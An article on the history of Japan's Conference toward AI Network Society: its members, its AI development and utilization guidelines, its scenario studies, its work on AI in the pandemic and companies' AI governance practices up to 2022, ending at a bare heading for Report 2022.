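# Annual reports of Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society, 2017–2023

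## The Conference, its purpose and how it made its reports

The Conference toward AI Network Society is a panel of experts that advises Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications on the social, economic, ethical and legal questions that artificial intelligence raises. The ministry, whose responsibilities include telecommunications, set up the Conference in October 2016. From 2017 to 2022 the Conference published one numbered report a year, and it issued guidance with some of them, first for AI developers and later for AI users. Tsuchiya (2018) called it "an advisory expert group" in *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation for the ministry. Its terms of reference give it no power to make rules, inspect companies or fine them, so its influence depends on persuasion and on the ministry's willingness to take its drafts to international meetings.

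### Members and committees

Under the ministry's *Terms of Reference of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2018), the head of the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, the ministry's research arm, convenes the Conference and names its chair, vice-chair and advisers. The institute's research department does the secretarial work. Meetings are open to the public unless the chair decides otherwise, and the ministry normally posts the papers on its website.

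Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo and later at Chuo University, chaired the panel that preceded the Conference. He was still chair when the Conference (2024) held its 28th meeting. The fullest breakdown of the other members is the August 2021 list in the ministry's *Conference toward AI Network Society: Report 2021* (2021). Besides Sudoh, a vice-chair and three advisers, it names 14 researchers from law, economics and other social and human sciences, 13 technical researchers, 11 people from industry and three from consumer groups. The industry members included the president of Fujitsu, the chairmen of NEC and Hitachi, the president of IBM Japan, and executives from Google, Microsoft Japan and Sony. Officials from other parts of government, including the economy ministry and the data protection authority, attended as observers.

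Researchers were by far the largest group. Industry members outnumbered consumer representatives by nearly four to one, and several of them ran companies that the guidance addressed. At the meeting on 19 December 2017, according to the Conference's *Record of Meetings*, members or their deputies from NTT Data, NEC, Microsoft, Google and Fujitsu gave talks, mostly on how to promote the use of AI, and two consumer representatives spoke about AI from the consumer's point of view.

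Smaller groups did most of the detailed work. In the first year there were two subcommittees, one on principles for development and one on impact assessment. The Committee on AI Governance, which became the main group working on the later reports, first met on 29 November 2018, according to the Conference's *Record of Meetings* for Report 2019. Its chair, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, had led the subcommittee on development principles. By 2021 there was also a committee on the economics of AI, which had its own subcommittee on data.

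### The predecessor panel and the Takamatsu proposal

The Conference inherited most of its ideas from a study panel on AI networking that the ministry's institute ran from February to June 2016. The Conference's *Background and Matters for Further Study*, a paper for its opening phase, recounts the panel's work. The panel had 37 members from the sciences, the humanities and the social sciences, including practising lawyers, but no company executives or consumer groups. The full panel met five times and its subgroups 13 times. It published an interim report on 15 April and Report 2016, subtitled *Impacts and Risks of AI Networking*, on 20 June.

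In Report 2016 the panel divided the risks of AI into two classes. The first covers failures of function, such as when someone hacks a system, its workings become opaque, or people lose control of it. The second covers harm to legal rights and interests, including accidents, crime, invasions of privacy and damage to democratic government. An accident can belong to both classes. The panel also drew up 20 trial scenarios about robots and a list of 20 tasks for the future. The tasks covered subjects as varied as technical interoperability, psychological dependence on AI and a possible basic income. The first task on the list was to write international principles for AI research and development.

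By then Japan had already begun on that first task. On 29 and 30 April 2016 it hosted the G7 ministers responsible for information and communications in Takamatsu, and Sanae Takaichi, the minister at the time, handed round a single page with eight proposed principles taken from the interim report. In the English of the ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, they were:

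- **Transparency:** being able to explain and verify how an AI network system behaves.
- **User assistance:** helping users and giving them suitable opportunities to choose.
- **Controllability:** ensuring that humans can control the system.
- **Security:** ensuring that the system is robust and dependable.
- **Safety:** taking care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
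- **Privacy:** taking care that it does not infringe their privacy.
- **Ethics:** respecting human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development.
- **Accountability:** developers answering to users and others with a stake.

The model was the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security. Takaichi proposed that the G7 countries lead an international discussion of such principles, with help from the OECD, and the other ministers agreed. What they agreed to was the discussion. They did not adopt the eight principles, which remained a Japanese draft. At home the idea moved quickly: the cabinet wrote the pursuit of internationally shared principles into its information technology strategy in May 2016 and its growth strategy in June. That autumn the ministry reorganised the study panel into the larger Conference, which first met on 31 October and had as one of its main jobs to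 turn the page from Takamatsu into a full draft. (All eight survive among the nine principles of 2017.)

Japan had offered the principles as a framework without legal force, and the Conference took the same approach. Such guidance is usually called soft law, and it relies on people choosing to follow it. The Conference's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017), referred to below as the draft development guidelines, explains that it was inappropriate to aim at regulation because AI technology was still developing. Years later the ministry made a fuller case in the AI Guidelines for Business, the single guideline that replaced the Conference's separate ones. It argued that legislation lags behind a fast and complicated technology and that detailed rules might inhibit innovation, so it is better to set goals and encourage voluntary effort. The argument is reasonable for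 2017, when few people knew what a detailed rule ought to contain, but the drawback of this approach is that a company can ignore the guidance without penalty. Japan has largely kept to it. Even after the country passed an AI act in 2025, the ministry described the government guideline issued under that act as a means of encouraging voluntary effort.

### AI networking and the Wisdom Network Society

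The Conference's *Report 2017 (Draft)* (2017) defines AI networking as the process by which AI systems connect to the internet or other communication networks and so form networks with each other or with other kinds of system. The "AI network" in the Conference's name refers to these connected systems, not to a neural network. The Conference studied them rather than single AI systems because connection makes both benefits and harms larger and lets them spread at once across any distance. A fault in a connected machine, unlike one in an isolated machine, may reach machines in another country, which is why the Conference sought international guidance.

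The predecessor panel had sketched four stages of AI networking, which the Conference took over as a frame of reference for assessing effects:

1. A single AI system works over a network without cooperating with other AI systems. By 2017 this was already happening in many places.
2. Several AI systems form a network and coordinate with one another.
3. AI networks that include sensors and actuators (devices that act on the physical world, such as motors) link up with the human brain or body and extend what people can physically do.
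4. People and AI networks coexist, with seamless cooperation between AI systems, between people and AI, and between people, in every part of social life.

The Conference noted that the third stage is a different kind of development from the second and, despite the numbering, need not come after it.

The fourth stage could be good or bad, and the predecessor panel coined the term Wisdom Network Society for the good version. The term draws on the difference between two Japanese characters, both read *chi*, one meaning knowledge and the other wisdom. Earlier Japanese visions of an information society and a knowledge society were about the circulation of data, information and knowledge. The panel used "wisdom" to mean the human ability to apply intelligence to data, information and knowledge in order to imagine what people and society should be like, and to solve the problems that stand in the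 way. In a Wisdom Network Society, people use AI networks to create, circulate and connect data, information and knowledge freely and safely, and thereby link their wisdom together. The term "wisdom network" describes the people who cooperate through the AI network, which is itself physical equipment.

The vision comes with eight basic ideals, which include access to the benefits for everyone, human dignity, fair competition, controllable and transparent AI networks, democratic participation in decisions about them, and lively local communities. Its practical core is that people should stay at the centre of society and make active use of AI networks, an idea that recurs in later reports under the name "human-centred". The vision is vague as a policy goal because its definition gives no way to tell whether a country has reached it. Indicators of prosperity and happiness were still listed as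 a future task in 2017.

### What counts as AI, and who is a developer

In the draft development guidelines, the Conference used "AI" to cover both AI software and AI systems. *AI software* is software that can change its own outputs or programs while in use, by learning from data, information or knowledge or by similar means. Machine-learning software is the example given, and a footnote adds that software can also change by reasoning from data or interacting with its surroundings. An *AI system* is any system that contains AI software, such as a robot or a cloud service.

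The Conference defined AI by its ability to change itself because software that keeps changing after it leaves the laboratory may come to behave in ways its developer could not foresee or prevent. Ordinary information technology does not pose this problem to the same degree. The definition also avoided naming a technique, because the Conference wanted guidelines that would not hold back any one line of research or become outdated when a technique did.

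Members disagreed about how much future AI the definition should cover. Most wanted it to include autonomous AI and any future artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's. They argued that experts disagreed about when general AI would arrive, that no sharp line separated it from specialised AI, and that public worries about it needed an answer. A minority thought it was too remote to include and feared that including it would restrict the freedom of research. The Conference adopted the majority's view but left the definition open to review.

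The words "in the course of use" create a more practical difficulty. Read strictly, they would exclude many AI products that learn before release and keep their internal settings fixed afterwards, because use changes neither their program nor, in any lasting way, their outputs. The footnote on reasoning probably covers these products, and the ministry never treated them as excluded. It was still using the same definition in a September 2023 presentation on generative AI.

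A *developer* is anyone who carries out research and development on AI systems, including a provider who offers a network service using a system it developed. A *user* is anyone who uses AI systems, including both the final user and a provider who passes on a service that someone else developed. Which term applies depends on the situation, so the same company can be a developer of one system and a user of another.

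The guidelines apply to AI systems that can connect to a network and to everyone who develops them, since there is little reason to exempt anyone from voluntary guidance. They exclude work in closed settings such as a laboratory or a secure sandbox (an isolated test environment), partly out of respect for academic freedom.

### How the Conference made Report 2017

Between October 2016 and June 2017 the Conference and its two subcommittees each met five times. The subcommittee on development principles worked on the guidelines. The subcommittee on impact assessment wrote scenarios of AI in use, such as drones searching for survivors after a disaster, and listed the likely benefits and risks of each. Some had objected that it made no sense to settle principles before anyone had a concrete picture of the possible benefits and risks, so the Conference ran a first round of scenarios to inform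 the guidelines.

The Conference held its first public consultation before there was a draft, inviting comments from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017 on a list of issues that the guidelines would have to resolve. In response to these and other comments, it stated explicitly that the guidelines were a set of points for developers to keep in mind and be accountable to users for, not a standard to comply with. It also settled the definitions described above and said it would consider separate guidance for users.

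The ministry then held an international forum at the University of Tokyo on 13 and 14 March 2017. Participants included officials from the United States, Germany, France, Italy and the European Union, as well as the OECD and two organisations prominent in the debate about AI at the time: the Partnership on AI, founded by large technology companies, and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The Conference concluded that participants broadly agreed on a human-centred society, the importance of developers' accountability and soft law as the right approach. This is the host's own, cautiously worded summary, but it gave the Conference grounds for presenting its draft as more than a national position.

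A second consultation, on the full draft report, ran from 14 June to 7 July 2017. It changed less than the first. The Conference added explanations to the guidelines and made minor corrections. It published the final report on 28 July, which the ministry announced in English in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017).

The secretariat did most of the drafting and revision, as minutes from 2022 show. On 22 June 2022 the members of the Conference (2022) and of the Committee on AI Governance met online for two hours. The secretariat presented a draft of Report 2022, members discussed it and could send in further comments, and the secretariat then revised the text. The Conference's *Report 2022* (2022) appeared on 25 July.

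The Conference appears not to have published a numbered Report 2023. In the presentation *Building an Environment for Safe AI Use in the Age of Generative AI*, Ogura (2023), a ministry official, dates a "restart" of the Conference to June 2023 and describes its task as reviewing and merging the existing guidelines, with a draft due that December. A timeline in the slides lists no report for 2023, but this is weak evidence because it also omits the reports of 2020 to 2022. The Conference continued to meet, holding its 31st meeting by e-mail in autumn 2025 (Conference, 2025).

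The table lists the six numbered reports. A dash means that the ministry's timeline of the Conference's work gives no subtitle for that year.

| Report | Published | Subtitle | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28 July 2017 | Toward Promotion of International Discussions on AI Networking | Draft development guidelines |
| 2018 | July 2018 | — | Draft principles for the use of AI |
| 2019 | August 2019 | — | AI Utilization Guidelines |
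| 2020 | July 2020 | — | The report itself |
| 2021 | August 2021 | Promotion of "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Implementation of AI in Society" | Study of AI in the pandemic; accounts of company practice |
| 2022 | 25 July 2022 | Further Promotion of "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Implementation of AI in Society" | Separate collection of good practices; review of both guidelines |

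## Reports 2017 to 2019: principles for developers, then for users

The Conference added a ninth principle, collaboration, to the eight from Takamatsu and put it first in the draft development guidelines of July 2017. Each principle is a single sentence with a commentary. The table is based on the Conference's summary in its overview of *Report 2017 (Draft)* (2017).

| Principle | What a developer should do |
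|---|---|
| Collaboration | Help systems connect and work together: share information, follow international standards, open up interfaces, license essential patents fairly |
| Transparency | Pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgements |
| Controllability | Pay attention to whether people can control the system |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not harm the life, body or property of users and third parties |
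| Security | Test the system's security in advance and build in protection throughout development |
| Privacy | Assess the risk of privacy violations in advance and build in safeguards |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and try to prevent unfair discrimination that stems from bias in training data |
| User assistance | Give users timely information, easy controls and real opportunities to choose |
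| Accountability | Explain the system's technical characteristics to users and others with a stake, and listen to them |

The Conference classed collaboration mainly as a way to increase benefits, and the last two principles as ways to win users' acceptance. The six in between are meant to limit risk, and under each, developers should act only as far as is possible or reasonable given the technology they have chosen.

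Under the controllability principle, for example, a developer should try to verify and validate the system before release, checking first that it is formally consistent and then that it is suitable. The developer should also consider whether supervision by people, or by other AI systems that people can trust, would work once the system is running. The Conference worried that an attack or a fault could put one system out of control and disable the systems connected to it. It therefore called for research into AI that could monitor, warn, stop or repair other AI, or disconnect it from the network. The qualification is a weakness, because a developer who picks a technique that is hard to control seems to have less to do.

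The transparency principle covers the ability to check a system's inputs and outputs and to explain its results. The commentary states that the principle does not envisage disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data, and that anyone interpreting it should also respect privacy and trade secrets. A bank could therefore meet the principle without showing customers or competitors how its lending model works.

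### Laboratory work and general AI

The guidelines apply once a developer connects a system to a network, so they don't cover work in closed laboratories or secure sandboxes. The Conference cited academic freedom as one reason for this exclusion. Another was that an unconnected system mostly affects its surroundings, so countries have less need to agree on how to build it.

The line is awkward because several principles concern work done before a system is connected, such as testing it in advance or trying to keep bias out of its training data. The sensible reading is that researchers may experiment freely in a closed setting, but anyone who plans to release the result should do this preparatory work there.

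The majority who wanted the guidelines to cover artificial general intelligence could point to widely differing forecasts of when it would arrive. A 2016 White House report that the Conference cited accepted private-sector experts' view that general AI was at least decades away, but also noted that half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. A Japanese non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, expected it in little more than ten years. The majority added that leaving out one kind of AI would breach the guidelines' commitment to technological neutrality, and that general AI might cause wider harm than specialised AI. Other bodies, including the European Parliament and the engineers' association IEEE, were already considering autonomous or general AI. Because the guidelines would not be binding, the majority saw little disadvantage in defining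 AI broadly.

The minority, who thought general AI too remote and feared for the freedom of research, preferred to wait and see how the technology developed. A Cabinet Office panel had recently shown similar caution by limiting its own study to AI that already existed or was certain to exist soon. The machine-learning company Preferred Networks later made a related point in its *Opinion to the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2018), addressed to the council that was drafting the government's general AI principles. The company wrote that the technical feasibility of general AI was not yet in sight. It argued that any discussion of "AI" must specify which information systems it concerns, because the substance of the discussion depends on them.

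The disagreement depends on whether voluntary guidance can hold back research. A laboratory can ignore such guidance, which supports the majority's position. But funders and customers may come to expect compliance, which is presumably what the minority feared. The outcome barely changed what developers had to do, because the Conference attached no separate requirement for general AI to any of the nine principles.

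### The scenario analysis

In its first round of scenarios, the subcommittee on impact assessment covered ten use cases: disaster response, vehicles, health, education and training, retail and logistics, manufacturing and maintenance, agriculture, lending, public infrastructure, and daily life. For each, it compared a stage where AI systems work separately with one where they form a network.

In the disaster scenario, one system analyses location and health data from a survivor's phone or wearable device and calls for rescue if the person's condition worsens. Camera drones search places that people cannot easily see, and another system advises people in shelters about their health. The expected gains are earlier rescue and less disease. However, a wrong inference could mean that no one calls for help, a network failure or a hacker could disable the drones, and missing medical information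 could lead to harmful advice.

Once the systems are linked, they can simulate supply and demand across the whole disaster area as conditions change. They propose how to allocate rescue teams, which routes ambulances and supply trucks should take, and how to divide supplies among shelters. If people delegate the decision as well, the network carries out its own proposals. Three new risks appear:

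- People who do not use AI may drop down the queue for rescue, or out of it altogether.
- One system may pursue its own best result and demand so much that the overall plan fails.
- False rumours may distort the information on which the network bases its decisions.

Linking systems therefore adds a problem of distribution to that of individual error, and a system can work exactly as its owner intended and still make the overall result worse. The subcommittee proposed setting limits on acceptable prediction error, agreeing in advance which decisions to delegate and on what conditions, and adopting common interfaces. It also wanted the people involved to start talking before a disaster and to have separate arrangements for communicating during one.

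The second round took the user's point of view and was to cover 12 sectors. Report 2017 covered three of them: town planning, health, and goods (making and delivering products). It compared AI networks within one field with networks that cross several. In one town-planning scenario, smart electricity meters show which homes are empty so that automated patrols can watch them, but a burglar who obtained the data could use it too. Report 2018 added public administration, mobility and housing. The Conference's *Report 2019 (Draft)* (2019) still listed the other six sectors, among them education, work and crisis management, as future tasks.

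These scenarios are useful as a checklist, but they cannot show which risks matter most. The subcommittee gave examples without estimating their likelihood, and it deliberately looked beyond what current law allowed. Some participants had asked for a fixed scale for rating benefits and risks, which the Conference conceded it had applied only in part.

The report also gave a cautious assessment of AI's effect on jobs. It cited research that ranked Japan fourth of 22 countries for the concentration of routine tasks in its labour market, which could expose workers to automation, especially those without permanent contracts. But it questioned the best-known predictions of mass unemployment, because they relied on subjective judgements about which occupations AI could replace and ignored the price of the technology and the creation of new jobs. Its firmest advice was to start changing education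 and training at once, since the results would take years to appear.

### What the Conference asked for in 2017

The requests that came with the draft development guidelines were modest:

- **Governments and international organisations** should create the conditions for dialogue among everyone with a stake in AI. Governments should also support developer communities and research.
- **Developers and users** should share good practice and work towards a common understanding of benefits and risks.
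- **Standards bodies** should publish recommended models that fit the guidelines.

The Conference hoped that the G7 and the OECD would use its draft to agree on a final international text, and that specialists would consider whether particular sectors needed additional guidelines. It advised governments to monitor the markets for AI services so that they could respond if competition or users' interests suffered, but to be slow to create new rules. One danger it wanted them to watch for was that competing companies might set prices through the same AI system, or through linked systems, and so weaken competition without an ordinary cartel agreement.

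### Report 2018: why users needed principles too

Guidance for developers could not be enough if AI kept changing after delivery, because it would then be learning largely from data supplied by users. For example, a developer may have tested a hiring system carefully and found no bias, but if the system keeps learning from one employer's decisions, it can acquire that employer's bias later, and only the employer is in a position to notice. Networks strengthen the case for guiding users too, because each additional user can increase both the benefits and the risks for all the others. Even when a product's settings stay fixed after release, a user can choose an unsuitable task, feed in poor data or trust the answer too much.

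To prepare the new principles, the Conference interviewed 17 companies, public agencies and industry bodies between January and April 2018. They worked in self-driving vehicles, medicine, recruitment and staff evaluation, finance, or the automation of factories and back offices. The Conference withheld their names and what they said to protect business plans. This may have encouraged frankness, but it means outsiders cannot check how far practical experience shaped the principles. Report 2018 does contain five case studies of its own, on fully self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis, hiring and staff evaluation, insurance, and public administration.

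The report's main product was a list of ten draft principles for the use of AI: proper use, proper learning, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, dignity and autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. Seven of the nine developer principles have a clear successor in this list. Ethics became dignity and autonomy, while discrimination, previously covered in the commentary on ethics, was addressed by a separate principle of fairness. Controllability and user assistance no longer appeared as headings, probably because they depend on how a developer builds the system. The two new principles, proper use and proper learning, cover what users decide for themselves.

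At this stage the principles were headings with points for discussion, and it was not yet settled who they were for. One respondent to the public consultation hoped the report would become widely known among companies. The Conference replied that the ministry would publicise it, but that any publicity should take into account that the principles were non-binding and intended for international discussion.

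### Report 2019: the AI Utilization Guidelines

Over the following year, the Committee on AI Governance developed the ten headings into the AI Utilization Guidelines, which the Conference issued in August 2019. The draft sets out who is involved in using AI, the phases each party goes through, and the points to consider in each phase, which an annex explains in detail. The principles also specify whom they address, as the table shows.

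| Principle | Whom it addresses | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Proper use | Users | Use AI within a proper scope, with a suitable division of roles between people and AI |
| Proper learning | Users, data providers | Pay attention to the quality of the data from which AI learns |
| Collaboration | AI service providers, business users, data providers | Pay attention to how systems and services work together (all users should watch for risks that networks create or amplify) |
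| Safety | Users | Take care that AI does not harm life, body or property |
| Security | Users, data providers | Pay attention to security |
| Privacy | Users, data providers | Take care not to infringe other people's privacy or their own |
| Dignity and autonomy | Users | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy |
| Fairness | AI service providers, business users, data providers | Watch for bias and take care that AI does not unfairly discriminate against anyone |
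| Transparency | AI service providers, business users | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgements |
| Accountability | AI service providers, business users | Answer to consumer users and others with a stake |

On transparency, the Conference noted in 2017 that if a bank cannot explain its AI system's decisions, it may be unable to answer customers or satisfy an inspector, and a city government in the same position may be unable to respond properly to a request for information. The draft development guidelines addressed the company that builds the system. The AI Utilization Guidelines apply almost the same wording to the company that offers it as a service and to the bank that uses it. The accountability principle then covers the last step, from the bank to its customer. Each step depends on the one before, since a bank can hardly explain a result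 if its supplier has given it no means of doing so. Neither set of guidelines provides a remedy when a supplier refuses, so the bank would have to secure the information by contract.

The Conference's general principle of proper use, which applied to everyone, raises the question of who makes the final decision. The government had already settled this for doctors. In December 2018 the health ministry stated that, under the existing law on medical practice, a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis or treatment still makes the final judgement and bears responsibility for it.

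Consumers had an uncertain place in the guidelines. Seven of the ten principles are addressed to users in general, and "user" had included the final user since 2017. But the three principles on fairness, transparency and accountability are not addressed to consumers, and the accountability principle treats them as people to whom businesses must answer. A year later, the Conference's *Report 2020 (Outline)* (2020) described the guidelines as "mainly" for AI service providers and business users, and gave consumer users a chapter of their own. It did not explain this choice. The most likely reason is that consumers have neither the information nor the control to carry out most of the steps. Report 2017 similarly remarks that companies should offer products that do not require expertise, rather than expect older people to become experts in AI.

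### The Social Principles and the OECD

While the Conference was working on its guidelines, the government produced a more general text, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The Cabinet Office, the ministry and four other ministries jointly ran a council that began work in May 2018, and the government adopted the text on 29 March 2019. Its seven principles are human-centredness; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation.

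The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* overlaps heavily with the Conference's lists but is meant for society as a whole, especially legislators and government bodies, which is why it includes education and competition policy. It calls on developers and businesses to set their own principles for developing and using AI. The Conference presented its two sets of guidelines as the practical help that companies would need to do so. The *Social Principles* states that AI has no clear definition at present, whereas the Conference had been working with one since 2017.

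The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. In June the G20, under Japan's presidency, endorsed principles drawn from them.

Japan's participation in the OECD's work is well documented. Susumu Hirano and another member of the Conference's subcommittees presented their work on the development guidelines at an OECD forum in November 2016. Hirano and Osamu Sudoh later sat on the expert group that drafted the principles, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. On 1 February 2019, members of the Committee on AI Governance discussed the group's draft with OECD staff in Tokyo. Japan and Canada also led the session on accountability at a G7 meeting of AI experts and interested groups in Montreal in December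 2018, with Conference member Koichi Hori as one of the chairs.

The Conference's influence on the text of the OECD recommendation is harder to establish. The Conference wrote that it had contributed actively to the recommendation and that Japan's proposal at the 2016 G7 meeting had prompted the OECD's discussions. The second claim is plausible because the proposal named the OECD and came three years before the recommendation. But the Conference did not identify, in either claim, a passage that the OECD wrote or changed because of the Conference.

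Many groups were publishing overlapping lists, so similar wording does not show whether one list influenced another. The European Commission's expert group, for example, issued seven requirements in April 2019 that also included transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. A more informative difference is that neither the OECD's list nor the Social Principles has a separate principle for collaboration between connected AI systems, the concern that gave the Conference its name. The finished AI Utilization Guidelines also cannot have shaped the OECD and G20 principles, since the ministry's own timeline places them two months after the G20's. Any influence must have come through earlier drafts or through the members.

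More specifically, the Conference wrote that the OECD's practical guidance of February 2020, which explains how to put the principles into effect, "reflected the contents of the AI Utilization Guidelines". This is plausible, since the guidelines came first and offered practical steps, but it is the Conference's own account, and the Conference did not specify which contents the OECD used.

In Japan, one clear sign that business had noticed the work came in February 2019, when the business federation Keidanren published an AI strategy that mentioned both the draft development guidelines and the draft principles for users. The mention shows awareness rather than adoption. The strategy was also closely linked to the Conference, because Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory, who headed the task force behind it, was a Conference member.

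## Reports 2020 to 2022: the pandemic and how companies govern AI

After issuing the AI Utilization Guidelines, the Conference stopped writing principles and began collecting examples of how organisations put them into practice, under the theme "the safe, secure, and trustworthy implementation of AI in society". The Conference's *Report 2020* (*報告書2020*, 2020) explains this change by arguing that public unease could hold back the use of AI, and that companies could reduce that unease by adopting their own principles. The Conference also thought that the international debate had moved from drafting principles to applying them.

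The Conference introduced hearings as a new method. Its chair, Osamu Sudoh, invited organisations whose work on AI looked advanced or ambitious to present and then discuss it. Unlike in 2018, the Conference named nearly all of the organisations, but it published only what they had agreed to release.

### Report 2020: the first hearings

Report 2020, published on 21 July, begins with a survey of how AI was being used against COVID-19. The Conference sorted the examples using an OECD scheme that runs from research and detection to economic recovery. The Canadian company BlueDot, for instance, had a system that searched news and other online sources in several languages and warned of the outbreak in December 2019. Another Canadian company, DarwinAI, released open-source software for detecting the disease in chest X-rays. The Conference compiled the survey from published material without testing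 how well the tools worked, and left hearings on the subject for the following year.

The next chapter looks ahead to about 2025 and 2035 and describes the "ecosystem" that AI networking would create, in which providers and users of AI depend on one another. The Conference classified future uses by who would benefit (individuals, companies or government) and added case studies in fields such as self-driving vehicles, health, finance and energy. The chapter is more an illustration than a prediction, because the Conference wanted to give people a shared picture of a society that had fully adopted AI.

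The other five chapters rest mainly on the hearings. The table follows the Conference's English outline.

| Chapter | Who took part | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and AI service providers | ABEJA, Fujitsu, IBM Japan, NTT Data, Oki Electric, Microsoft, one anonymous presenter | Principles bring no direct profit but build trust; too few companies have them |
| Business users | Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group, Tokyo's metropolitan government, Yamaha, one anonymous presenter, a Conference member | Companies that run an AI business like any other are likely to run into legal and ethical trouble |
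| Consumer users | The Consumer Affairs Agency and three individuals | Consumers need plain guidance; devices such as smart speakers could help older and disabled people |
| Security | Japan Network Security Association | Attacks on AI systems need closer technical study |
| Insurance | Tokio Marine & Nichido, Sompo Japan | Insurance can provide a safety net, but existing law makes it hard to decide who is liable |

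One case in the business chapter was about a failure at Rikunabi, a job-hunting website that had sold employers forecasts of how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer. Hiroyuki Sanbe, a member of the Conference, analysed what had gone wrong, so this account did not come from the company itself.

In the security chapter, the Conference distinguished between attacks on AI, attacks by people using AI, and attacks by AI acting on its own. It concentrated on attacks on AI and conceded that nobody had yet studied attacks by AI acting on its own in detail. In the insurance chapter, it favoured combining liability cover with audits, since an insurer can hardly price a risk without some measure of the system's quality.

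Report 2020 asked companies to adopt principles and to check their own compliance, for example through a committee with outside members. It asked government to do little beyond helping to spread the guidance. It gave most of the tasks to the Conference itself, which was to gather more cases, study checklists and consider external audits. The Conference had found no examples of such audits. It also planned to talk to start-ups, which might lack the staff for this kind of work.

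### Report 2021: comparing responses to COVID-19

The Conference's *Report 2021* (*報告書2021*, 2021), published on 4 August, covered the pandemic more fully. The Conference divided the crisis into the outbreak, the spread of infection and the shift to a new normal. It described ten uses of AI across these stages, from developing vaccines to matching jobseekers with employers, and examined three applications more closely.

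One of the three was parcel delivery, where online shopping had worsened a shortage of drivers. An AI system would use data from household electricity meters and past deliveries to predict who was at home, then plan the driver's route. Drivers would make fewer wasted trips and emit less carbon dioxide. But a leak of this data could help burglars, as in the Conference's 2017 scenario about automated patrols. Each local authority also had its own rules on personal data, which made it hard to run one system across a region. Parliament had already passed a law in May 2021 to create common national rules.

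The international comparison covered Japan, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Estonia, Finland, China, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Taiwan. The Conference looked for places that ranked in the top 20 of an Oxford University AI readiness index and had either many or few COVID-19 deaths relative to their population. Taiwan was not in the top 20, but the Conference included it because of its distinctive approach to contact tracing.

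Governments in several places used AI to forecast infections, read lung scans, answer questions through chatbots, show where crowds were forming and speed up loans to struggling businesses. They differed most in their contact-tracing apps. China, South Korea and Taiwan made the apps compulsory to some degree, sometimes with penalties, and collected location data and other information such as purchases or camera images. Japan and the Western countries let individuals choose whether to use them and collected less data. Some of these apps contained no AI, but the Conference included them because they showed how differently governments balance public health against privacy. It suggested that experience of earlier epidemics, such as SARS and MERS, might have made some populations more willing to accept intrusion.

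The comparison does not show which approach saved more lives. The Conference considered death rates in making its selection but did not try to link them to the use of AI, and it noted that governments had also taken many other measures. It concluded that Japan should develop technology that improves services without lowering privacy protection, and that the two guidelines might need to address which principles could give way in an emergency.

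A hearing on drug research showed a limit of AI in a new epidemic. AI can sometimes predict which compounds will work without the need for simulations, but it had almost no past cases of the new virus to learn from. Yasushi Okuno of Kyoto University had used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate how 2,128 drug candidates would bind to proteins that the virus needs to multiply. The simulation took ten days, whereas laboratory tests would have taken months. Researchers abroad had also rated some of the highest-ranked drugs well.

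### How companies said they controlled AI

Okuno was the first of 23 presenters between November 2020 and April 2021. Eighteen were companies, ranging from Google, Sony and Hitachi to small firms that sell legal or weather software. The others were a second professor, a public research institute, the city of Aizuwakamatsu and the research laboratory of NHK, the public broadcaster. No consumer group gave a presentation. The Conference put three main questions to them:

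1. What can developers and users do to advance safe, secure and trustworthy AI, or to make society more willing to accept it?
2. What problems do they face in doing so, and how could they solve them?
3. What conditions does society need to put in place?

NTT Data, an IT services company, gave one of the most detailed answers. It already had AI principles but found that its project teams needed tools to apply them. It drew on about 300 AI projects to write a standard development process with templates, and it added a quality check. A team first fills in a questionnaire about the project's risks, then works through about 80 items on designing the AI, preparing data, and building and evaluating the model. In-house experts review the answers and send back advice.

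The check exposed a fault in one of NTT Data's own projects. The team had not decided at the start how people would use the system, so it built the model with data that differed from what the system would handle in operation, and the model was not accurate enough. This type of error is common, and a checklist is an easy way to find it. However, one example is not enough to judge how many such faults the checklist catches or misses.

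Google described a review process in which a central team decides which of the company's AI principles apply to a project and consults specialists in areas such as fairness, security and privacy. Reviewers then weigh how significant and how likely the possible benefits and harms are. Product researchers carry out technical tests, sometimes with outside advice, and make any changes the review calls for. The hardest cases go to a council of senior executives. Google records the decisions as precedents, which should make later reviews more consistent, but people inside the company still make the final decision.

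Fujitsu Laboratories reported that the accuracy of a model for assessing credit risk fell from 91% to 69% within a year because the incoming data had changed, a problem that checks before release cannot solve. The company had developed a method that monitors such declines and repairs the model automatically, which brought accuracy back to 89%. This result is stronger evidence than a description of procedures, although it comes from one example that the developer chose.

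Many presenters said that people, not AI, made the final decision. Fujifilm, for example, designed its diagnostic software to check a doctor's conclusion rather than replace it, even though the software could detect more than specialists under certain conditions. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a public research body, warned that a system that explains its own decisions could produce a convincing but false justification for a bad one, and that nobody yet had a good way to check such explanations.

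The Conference's summary of the report, *報告書2021（概要）* (2021), based its advice on these accounts. It encouraged companies to write their own guidelines, set up bodies to apply them, check quality and bias, and train staff. The ministry and the Conference were to publicise the cases, especially among users, consider revising the guidelines, present Japanese practice abroad, and study the regulation that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The summary also advised ministries and local authorities to train their own staff.

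### Report 2022: good practices and the supply chain

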